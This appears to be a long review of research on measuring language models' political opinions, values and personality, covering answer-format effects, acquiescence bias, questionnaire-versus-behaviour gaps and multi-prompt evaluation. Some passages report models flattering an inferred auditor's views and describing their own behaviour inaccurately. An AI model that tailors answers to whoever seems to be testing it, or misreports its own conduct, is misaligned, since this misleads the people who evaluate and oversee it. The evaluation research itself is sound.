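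The test's structure lets us check this against the political shift that Röttger and colleagues reported, towards right-wing and libertarian answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's hidden scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 the social one, and one neither. Agreement counts as left on half of the economic propositions and as right on the other half. The social propositions split 31 to 12, and judging by their wording, the 31 are those on which agreement is the authoritarian answer (for example, "an eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth").

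Disagreeing is the libertarian answer to 31 of the 43 social propositions, so a model that started disagreeing at random would move in the libertarian direction 72% of the time. In Röttger and colleagues' results, 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes on the social scale and 69.2% of Mistral's were libertarian, apparently 11 and 9 changes out of 13. A habit of disagreeing would give about the same result. The rightward shift rests on even fewer changes, apparently 4 of 6 for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. It could also have a mechanical cause. Models that lean left in multiple choice have mostly agreed with left-wing propositions, and they can only switch to disagreement on propositions they agreed with, so switching would tend to move them right.

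The overall rate of disagreement supports the same conclusion. A perfectly consistent libertarian, whether left-wing or right-wing, would disagree with 40 of the 61 scored propositions, or 66%, but the human annotators labelled 79% of the sampled free-form texts as disagreement.

It is harder to say which format distorted the answers. In the multiple-choice prompts, the two "agree" options came last, and *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, lists preferences for the last option and for agreement as known biases of language models. But an opinion piece or a debate may invite objections more than a questionnaire does. The multiple-choice prompts also warned that the user would lose their job, and the free-form prompts did not. Because the experiment changed all of these features at once, it shows that format had a large effect but not which feature caused it.

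Evaluators can test for a habit of agreeing by asking the same question in reverse. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?", so that answering yes to both is a contradiction. *AuAu* relies on surveys that already contain statements worded in opposite directions. The problem extends beyond politics. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that putting questions in a yes-or-no format significantly changed answers across several models, tasks and languages.

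Balanced wording cancels out a model's tendency to agree, but it also makes a model with no discernible views look like a centrist. The smallest model Debevc and colleagues tested, which had 1 billion parameters, landed near the centre of the political compass. Its answers to individual propositions leaned left about as often as right, and libertarian about as often as authoritarian, as they would if the model ignored the propositions.

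### Local rather than global claims

Röttger and colleagues end with three recommendations:

- Use evaluations that match what users are likely to do in a specific application, for example by examining the politics of what a model writes instead of asking for its opinions.
- Accompany every evaluation of values or opinions with extensive robustness tests.
- Make local claims, limited to the setting of the test, and avoid global claims about what a model believes.

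"GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with these propositions when asked for short opinion pieces in English" is a local claim, while "GPT-3.5 is left-wing" is a global one.

The first recommendation goes further than their own free-form experiment, because few users ask a chatbot for a firm opinion on a fixed list of propositions. Röttger and other researchers later built IssueBench, a collection of realistic writing requests, to come closer to meeting that recommendation. The third is the hardest to follow, because much of the public interest is in global claims and a developer can't test every possible use separately. Röttger and colleagues do allow that some general statements may be justified. The models they tested took the same side on a number of propositions under every prompt, and the researchers thought it plausible that further training would make later models steadier.

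### The same problem in cultural surveys

Researchers also use questionnaires to claim that a model reflects one country's values more than another's. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identified three assumptions behind such claims: that the result does not depend on how the survey is laid out, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can make the model answer as a member of a given culture would.

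The researchers tested the first assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. Every model's answers changed significantly, and the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

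That benchmark is easier to reach than it sounds. On a four-point scale, one step is worth 0.33, so a model reaches it by moving one step on about a third of the questions. National figures are close together because they average over many people. The comparison undermines any claim that a model resembles, say, France more than Germany. It does not show that the answers are random, although the paper's title suggests they are.

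Khan and colleagues also found little support for the other two assumptions. When they grouped models and countries by only a few cultural dimensions, the groups were close to random and depended heavily on the dimensions chosen. Even with carefully optimised prompts, the models' patterns of answers were unlike people's.

An earlier study inferred models' preferences by making them choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. In a case study, Khan and colleagues report that the earlier study's main findings did not replicate once a model could say that it was indifferent.

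### What stays the same across prompts

Two other studies from 2024 found more regularity. One of them, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* by Ceron, Falk and colleagues, used statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and checked whether a model's stance stayed the same when the statements were reworded. Larger models were more reliable. They consistently favoured environmental protection and the welfare state, both left-wing positions in these questionnaires, and took the right-wing position on law and order. They had no consistent preference on migration and foreign policy.

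This partly answers Röttger and colleagues by showing that some positions can be recovered despite the noise. It also supports their advice to make local claims. A single left-right coordinate mixes issues on which a model leans consistently with issues on which it doesn't, and leaning right on crime can offset leaning left on welfare.

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues looked for regularity in the arguments models give for their stances. They gave six models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test under 420 different prompts and searched the roughly 156,000 replies for tropes, which are similar phrases that recur across prompts. The stances differed between closed and open answers, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiments, but the models repeated similar justifications across prompts, sometimes for opposite stances. A reader might therefore see the same few arguments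 however the question is phrased, and this could matter more than the stance itself. However, an argument that can support either side is weak evidence of a model's position.

### Newer models often stay neutral when they can

All the models in Röttger and colleagues' experiments are obsolete, but their successors still avoid taking sides. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The share of these answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

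Training for chat seems to make models more likely to give neutral answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The share of neutral answers to political posts rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. A forced choice prevents the neutral answers that this training made more common.

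Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, suggests that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forced choice. She had Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Before training for chat, the model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. After training, it set out several perspectives on every political prompt. Tam did not give the model a forced-choice questionnaire, so she interprets the earlier results but does not test them. The model's balanced default also doesn't show what it does when a user asks for a one-sided essay.

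Some models still don't give a usable answer when pressed to choose. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums. In the main version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable vote in 98% of cases, though the paper counted long or ambiguous replies as refusals.

### Comparing the two formats on newer models

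In *Framing the Narrative*, the most thorough recent comparison, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the multiple-choice version, models answered on a five-point scale that included a neutral option. In the open version, they wrote up to 50 words in reply to a question that did not directly ask for their own opinion, and three LLM judges placed each reply on the same scale.

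For the seven open-weight models, answers in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58, but they fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of cases.

Some of the mismatch between the formats comes from the judges' errors. On a sample of 200 replies, the judges' median rating correlated at 0.85 with the human consensus and fell on the same side in 80.5% of cases. If the errors were random, removing them would raise the correlation between the formats from 0.58 to roughly 0.58 / 0.85, or 0.68. The wording of the questions also differed, since the multiple-choice version might ask whether the model agreed that immigration depresses wages, while the open version asked how immigration depresses wages. The results therefore put an upper limit on the effect of the answer format alone.

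Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also changed politically loaded terms while asking about the same policy. One version of a question mentioned "Russia's unprovoked invasion" and the Ukrainian government, and the other mentioned "Russia's special military operation" and "the Kiev regime". The open-weight models switched sides between versions in 24.0% of pairs in multiple choice and 9.8% in open text. The three closed models switched in 7.3% of pairs in multiple choice and 1.2% in open text. Nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice switches came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each stayed below 1%.

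The 9.8% figure depends on the judges, so these numbers favour free-form answers less clearly than they seem to. With one judge at a time, the figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, and the top of that range is close to the multiple-choice rate. The researchers had also predicted that framing would generally affect open text more than multiple choice, but this held only for loaded assumptions, not for loaded terms. When a question took a partisan claim for granted, eight of the ten models shifted more in open text.

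Osman and colleagues found less agreement between formats with more natural material. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and had models label their own stance in five multiple-choice prompts, write a reply to the politician, and write a comment to accompany the shared post. Gemma 3 12B gave the same label on at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts in 73% of 2,000 cases. In those cases, the label matched the stance of the written reply only 59.8% of the time and that of the comment 55.4% of the time. This is the clearest example here of a result that is stable within one format but does not carry over to another.

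The model did not necessarily take opposite sides in the remaining cases. Two annotators examined 30 disagreements, covering 90 responses. They found 3 wrong labels from the judge and 22 responses that expressed only weak or qualified support or opposition. In 9 responses the model said it lacked information, and 10 missed the main point of the post. Short political posts are often unclear, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

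The evidence from Debevc and colleagues is more favourable to multiple choice, but more limited. They compared scoring the options directly with having the model write an answer and then classify it. Ordinary chat answers differed from direct scoring by about 0.7 points on both the economic and social scales, too little to rule out chance with only 12 matching prompts per model. When Qwen 3 models reasoned before answering, the gap grew to 1.9 points on the economic scale and 1.5 on the social scale.

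Reasoning also made the Qwen models' chat results steadier across prompts, reducing the typical spread by 44% on the social scale and 15% on the economic scale. But the average economic position moved 0.33 points to the left, so the steadier result was not just a more precise estimate of the old position. The reasoning and non-reasoning modes used different sampling settings, which may account for part of the difference.

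Answer format can also change model rankings outside politics. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so a stereotyped answer reveals bias. Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of any model tested when given answer options (16.4%) and the lowest without them (1.4%). However, the judge tended to label unclear replies as "unknown", which lowers the measured bias in the open format even if the model is no less biased.

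None of these comparisons of written and multiple-choice answers includes a leading laboratory's strongest model. *Framing the Narrative* tested only small, fast versions of the closed models, with reasoning switched off.

### Default answers in newer models

The tendency to agree has not disappeared either, and it can look like a political effect. In their multiple-choice test of partisan assumptions, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models statements from both sides of each issue and reversed the scores for one side. Let *p* be the average agreement with one side's statements and *q* the average agreement with the other side's, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The measured effect is then

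*p* − (6 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − 6.

For the open-weight models, the effect was 4.29 + 2.47 − 6 = 0.76. Because the formula adds the two averages, the effect grows whenever a model agrees more with statements from either side. The researchers found that the open-weight models agreed with both sides in 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, and that these combinations produced 38.0% of the effect. For the closed models, the figures were 8.7% and 16.3%. Agreeing with both sides can be reasonable, since immigrants might pay more in taxes than they receive and still lower some people's wages.

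Other models have different defaults. In Osman and colleagues' study, the Israeli model DictaLM never consistently opposed posts from any political group. In Barmettler's referendum study, xAI's Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of 48 proposals and a large Mistral model on 8. Grok rejected 91% of proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same result, because rejecting a proposal nearly always keeps things as they are.

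A model may also infer from the questionnaire who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that political scores shifted when they changed the asker's stated identity but kept the questions the same. In *Framing the Narrative*, telling a model that the user was liberal instead of conservative moved its multiple-choice answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. A bare list of political propositions with no stated user still resembles a researcher's test much more than a voter's question, and a model could respond to that resemblance too.

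## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour in ordinary requests

In the Political Compass experiments, changing the format changed the opinions a model expressed. Psychological questionnaires raise a related problem, because psychologists use them to predict what people will do. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, often hoping a quick test will predict how a chatbot will treat its users.

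A questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, with a rating scale. The 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) measures five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeing with "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" raises the agreeableness score. Each item in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The PVQ-40 measures ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and security. To test a model, a researcher puts each item in a prompt, tells the model to reply with one phrase from the scale, converts the replies to numbers and averages them for each trait or value.

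A score could predict behaviour in several senses:

- **Between models:** a model that rates itself as more cautious than other models also acts more cautiously than they do.
- **Between values:** the values that a model rates highest are the ones its replies favour most.
- **Between conditions:** when a change of prompt raises a model's score, its behaviour moves the same way.

Questionnaires predict human behaviour only moderately well. According to figures cited by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, while stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. A weak correlation between a language model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour is therefore not necessarily peculiar to language models.

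### Questionnaires and probable replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested eight open models with the PVQ-40, the BFI-44 and a shorter version of each (PVQ-21 and BFI-10). They asked every item twice, with the scale in opposite orders, and averaged the answers.

To measure behaviour, they used Value Portrait, a dataset with 104 real queries and five prewritten replies to each. The queries come from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. In one, for example, a person wonders whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. The dataset's creators had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking and fill in the two short questionnaires. The creators linked a reply to a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to rate the reply as more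 similar to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30).

Song and colleagues then computed the probability that each model assigned to each reply. For a value *c*, a query *s* and a linked reply *r*,

score(*c*) = average over queries of [average over linked replies of log P(*r* | *s*)].

The top value in this profile is the one whose linked replies the model is most likely to produce. The table shows how well the rankings of values and traits agreed, averaged over the eight models. The last column gives the same comparison after dividing each reply's log-probability by its length.

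| Rankings compared | Whole-reply probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and PVQ-40 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies and PVQ-21 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Replies and BFI-44 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies and BFI-10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than with the replies, however the researchers scored the replies. But high agreement in the first two rows is to be expected, because each short questionnaire is a cut-down version of the long one. Rankings of five traits are also noisy, and for single models the correlation between replies and the BFI-44 ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Benevolence ranked high in both the replies and the questionnaire results. It came first in the replies of seven models and was among the top three values on the PVQ-40 for all eight.

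A second comparison tested consistency, since a model that tends to be agreeable should favour agreeable answers on many different items. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measured explained 53% of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. On the BFI-44, the trait an item measured explained 49%, compared with 9% by chance. In the replies, the linked value explained about 4%, no more than random labels would.

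### Items that reveal what they test

Song and colleagues attribute the consistency on questionnaires to wording that reveals which trait an item measures. The word "forgiving" points to agreeableness, so a model can give matching answers to all the agreeableness items without behaving agreeably anywhere else. Training for helpfulness could also teach the model which answers look good.

They asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given value or trait, and scored the answers with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the Value Portrait items. The 0.09 is hard to interpret, because a model that always answered "yes" would score only about 0.12, and a careful human reader might not spot the links between items and values or traits either, since they come from correlations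 in people's ratings.

The researchers got better evidence by rewording all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the BFI-44, the variation explained by the trait fell in every model, and overall from 49% to 24%. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance (p = 0.078). On average, answers to both questionnaires agreed more with the replies after the rewording. The rewritten items are also more specific, which might make people's answers less consistent too.

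Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the variation explained rose from 42% to 61% with tuning on the original PVQ-40 but stayed at about 45% on the reworded items. The tuning effect was smaller on the reworded items in all four pairs, but with so few pairs, even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.0625.

Questionnaires can also exaggerate the effect of a persona. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and −0.03 for the replies.

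### How far to trust the reply measure

Song and colleagues used the human data to check whether questionnaires and Value Portrait measure related things, because if they don't, a mismatch between them would reveal little about language models. They estimated the links between replies and values from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, rotating the groups. People identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profile (p = 0.001), so the two measures are related to some degree.

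That relationship is very weak, however, with partial correlations of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits, so the match explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation. The participants also only rated replies they were shown, rather than writing or choosing their own. The human result is therefore a poor benchmark for how closely a model's questionnaire answers should match its reply probabilities. Replies in the human data also did not group significantly by personality trait, so the absence of grouping in the models is informative only for values.

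Reply length is also a problem. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer replies usually get lower scores. A 100-token reply with an average of −1.5 per token scores −150, while a 130-token reply with an average of −1.3 scores −169, even though its tokens are more likely on average. If the replies linked to one value happen to be long, that value will rank low for every model. Dividing by length removes this penalty, but it also removed all of the positive agreement between replies and value questionnaires. Agreement is low under both scoring rules, though its exact size depends on the rule.

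The replies were also prewritten rather than generated by the models. As a check, the researchers sampled ten replies per query from each model and ranked them by probability alongside the five prewritten ones. For both Gemma models, the most probable prewritten reply had a median rank of 11, so in at least half of the queries all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any prewritten one. For the two GPT-OSS models, the most probable prewritten reply usually ranked first. The measure may therefore be a poor guide to what a Gemma model would write. The rewriting experiment does not depend on these probabilities, so it is stronger evidence against questionnaires.

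### Choosing an action

Other researchers have treated a choice between actions as the behaviour to predict. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered 15,000 four-option questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had written the options so that each option would express a different Schwartz value. In one post, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. The mother's options include proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement and reminding him of family traditions.

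The models' PVQ-40 profiles correlated with their choices at 0.32. For 47 people who did both tasks, the correlation was 0.41. With only ten values in a profile, the two correlations are not reliably different from zero or from each other, so the study does not show that models are less consistent than people.

Both tasks used fixed options, so a difference between ticking a box and writing an answer cannot explain the gap. The options themselves might, because some may be better advice than others. Most people would probably suggest the meeting whatever they think of tradition, in which case the choice mainly reflects how sensible the options are. That could explain why the models' choice profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with one another, and why their average correlated at 0.99 with the human average. It could also explain why the choices varied less than the questionnaire answers (2.5%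 compared with 9.3%) when Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built their situations from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They first rewrote each statement as advice, so "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should try this. A model then wrote 16 dilemmas per statement, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. After checks by three annotators, 2,262 dilemmas remained. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

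Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements and then answered each dilemma 20 times, and an LLM judge identified the action each answer recommended. The comparison with self-reports included only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, so that an obvious right answer would not hide a model's own tendency. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Ranking the models by their self-reports also often gave a different order from ranking them by their advice.

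The first of these results is weaker than it looks because a rating below 4 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of dilemmas. The researchers had also deliberately kept dilemmas on which people were split, so a model could recommend the impulsive action in 55% of them and still recommend caution in most everyday situations. The mismatch in the order of the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two scales.

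The second measure could also contribute to the gap because its written answers were not fully free. The prompt limited them to two sentences and told the model to recommend exactly one action. Without these instructions, most models often said that both options were possible. Taubenfeld and colleagues defend the instructions as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear answer, so their results apply less clearly to a user who would accept a balanced reply.

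### Rating what models write

The study closest to ordinary use, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), let the models write without such limits. To address the objection that human personality traits might not suit language models, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups with high internal consistency.

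To measure behaviour, he collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column shows the reliability of the human ratings, estimated by comparing random halves of the ratings.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
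|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference (stays in scope) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings lower any correlation, and a standard correction estimates what it would be without the noise:

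corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings).

For guardedness, the self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, so correcting the correlation for noise in the ratings gives roughly −0.14 / √0.62, or −0.18. Noise in the ratings therefore does not explain the missing relationship. People and judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions did not match. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity is a partial exception, though with 25 models its correlation of 0.40 could still be chance. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

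In the responsiveness row, self-reports matched LLM judges' ratings well (0.53) but matched the ratings of people who read a sample of the same replies much less closely (0.18). Checking self-reports only against LLM judges may therefore be misleading, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Contreras concludes that the gap comes from self-report, not from the use of traits borrowed from humans. He acknowledges that the models may instead answer differently whenever the format changes, which would also fit his results. His questionnaire included some multiple-choice scenarios about the same traits as the rating items. The two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07), although both were self-reports. His twenty prompts are also a narrow sample of behaviour. Under either explanation, an evaluator who wants to know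 how cautious a chatbot is will get better evidence from rated replies than from the chatbot's description of itself.

### Rating, choosing and writing about one situation

In most of these comparisons, the situation changes along with the format. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the situation fixed. For each of 5,144 situations, including those in Value Portrait, a model rated prewritten responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. *STONIC* tested 35 versions of open models, 15 of them without chat training. Only 17 of the 35 gave enough usable ratings and choices for a comparison.

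Models' ratings of responses predicted their later choices. The median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. The relationship was positive for all 17 models in all four sets of situations, and ten models passed every statistical check. So a model's stated approval can predict its behaviour when it later chooses between the same responses it rated.

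Ratings and choices agreed less with written answers than with each other. When the researchers converted all three into rankings of the ten Schwartz values, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written answers, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers. The PVQ-40, which describes no particular situation, correlated at only 0.04 with the written answers. One model, GLM-4.7, gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, consistently chose a different response when comparing pairs, and wrote about legal options and safety in its own answer.

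Much of this decline could come from how the written answers were measured. The ratings and choices were about the same prewritten texts, so the value rankings drawn from them share material that a new answer lacks. The main scoring program found a value in only 53% of the written answers, too few to meet the researchers' own standard for a firm conclusion. Another program found several values in 96% of them. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on which values appeared in a sample of 200 answers (κ = 0.42).

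One test avoided the scoring programs by asking the models to choose between their own earlier answers and the prewritten ones. All 17 models that met the criteria chose their own more often, usually by a wide margin. A model's written answers therefore predict its later choices, though the model might be recognising its own style instead of acting on a value.

### Asking about the exact behaviour

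Ratings in *STONIC* may have predicted choices because they concerned specific responses, whereas personality items are deliberately general. Two related studies compared general and specific questions. The earlier one, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), found that training for chat made models' Big Five scores about 40% less variable, but the steadier scores still predicted little. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavioural tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from people, which is close to chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

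Kocielnik and colleagues then replaced the general items with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a risky card game. They tested 11 models, presenting the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table shows the correlations between the answers and the behaviour across different settings of the same model.

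| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, the pooled correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40 with every type of question about each task included, which is close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five scores stayed at or below 0.07 on the same tasks. But a model that can see its earlier answers may be following them, and real users do not begin by giving a chatbot a questionnaire. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for stereotypes was stable but reversed, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias accompanying more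 stereotyped answers. The researchers compare this to people who try to suppress a bias, but an evaluator who relied on the stated intentions would wrongly expect less stereotyped answers.

The questionnaire's predictions collapsed for giving in to users because the models' behaviour was inconsistent between the two settings, not because the questionnaire was misleading. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in both settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). No questionnaire could have predicted behaviour in both, and repeating this one more often would only have measured the intentions more precisely.

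## What averaging over prompts fixes and what it leaves

Evaluators can deal with unstable results by keeping the test's format but running it with many prompts. The simplest way is to shuffle the answer options, so that a model's preference for a letter or position favours every answer equally often. They can also report the range of scores over many layouts, as FormatSpread does, or the average over many paraphrases of the instructions. These methods all make a result more repeatable, but whether they also bring it closer to the model's behaviour in use depends on what the prompts have in common.

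### Averages and maximums over paraphrases

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued for multi-prompt evaluation in *State of What Art?*, based on about 6.5 million test runs. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and a human annotator discarded the 10% to 16% of paraphrases that were incorrect, leaving well over 100 per task. Model rankings were strongly consistent across paraphrases on only 2 of the 25 tasks. In one task, the model has to give a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instructions lowered the average accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

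Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it:

- **Average over paraphrases:** for the developers of a general model, who want to show how well it copes with different wordings.
- **Maximum over paraphrases:** for someone building a product that puts each user's input into one fixed template, since they can choose the template that works best.
- **Combined score:** for a platform with many uses. It equals maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)), so a model loses credit if its best result is far above its average.

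On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

The study scored answers with fixed rules, mostly exact matching, so some scores may be low because the rules missed correct answers. Averaging does not remove this problem, because if a rule misses many correct answers under most paraphrases, the average will also be too low.

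### Estimating the whole distribution from few runs

Running a full test under 100 templates costs 100 times as much as running it once. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a cheaper method, PromptEval, which estimates the score under every template from a small share of the runs. It has five steps:

1. Set up a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. A cell is 1 if the model answers that question correctly under that template and 0 if not. A template's score is the average of its row.
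2. Run a small, balanced sample of the cells. The program repeatedly takes a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so no row or column stays nearly empty.
3. Fit a statistical model to the results. The simplest version adapts the formula from item response theory. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))), where θ now measures how well the template works instead of the model's skill, and β is the question's difficulty. Other versions estimate θ from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks, so that results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.
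4. Fill the empty cells with the predicted probabilities and average each row.
5. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median or any other quantile.

Suppose the program runs one template on 4 of 100 questions and the model gets 3 right. Those four results alone would give a score of 75%. If the predicted probabilities for the other 96 questions average 0.60, the estimated score is (3 + 96 × 0.60) / 100, or 60.6%.

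Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against complete results for 15 open models under 100 templates on MMLU. With as much computation as two ordinary runs of the test, it estimated the quantiles accurately. Estimating the median took the fewest runs, and estimating the extremes took the most. In the complete results, overall MMLU scores were fairly stable, and Llama 3 70B ranked first under every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models. A subject has only about 250 questions on average, so changes in individual answers cancel out less completely than they do over the whole test.

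The formula in step 3 assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. Other evidence suggests that this is often false. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models and found that the interaction between the wording and the example accounted for 54% of the variability at the level of single examples. PromptEval could therefore predict single answers poorly and still estimate total scores well, because errors in both directions largely cancel over many questions. The proof that its estimates converge on the true distribution also assumes that the fitted model is correct, so the comparison with complete results is the better evidence.

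Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. The second reading is doubtful for MMLU, because the templates were different layouts of a multiple-choice question that an inexperienced user is unlikely to type. PromptEval requires a pool of templates but leaves open how to choose it.

### Reported prompts and best prompts

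A benchmark's default prompt often produces higher scores than a typical prompt would. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instructions produced scores above the estimated average for the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) found a similar pattern in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can search or compare them. It tested six of these models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts for each, and most models' published scores were above the median for their prompts.

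Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could put any of the six models in first place by giving that model its best prompts and the others their worst. Developers don't control their competitors' prompts on a public leaderboard, so a more realistic test is to give only one model its best prompts and leave the others on their defaults. This moved the fifth-place model up to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend publishing the distribution of scores, or at least a measure of sensitivity next to the single score.

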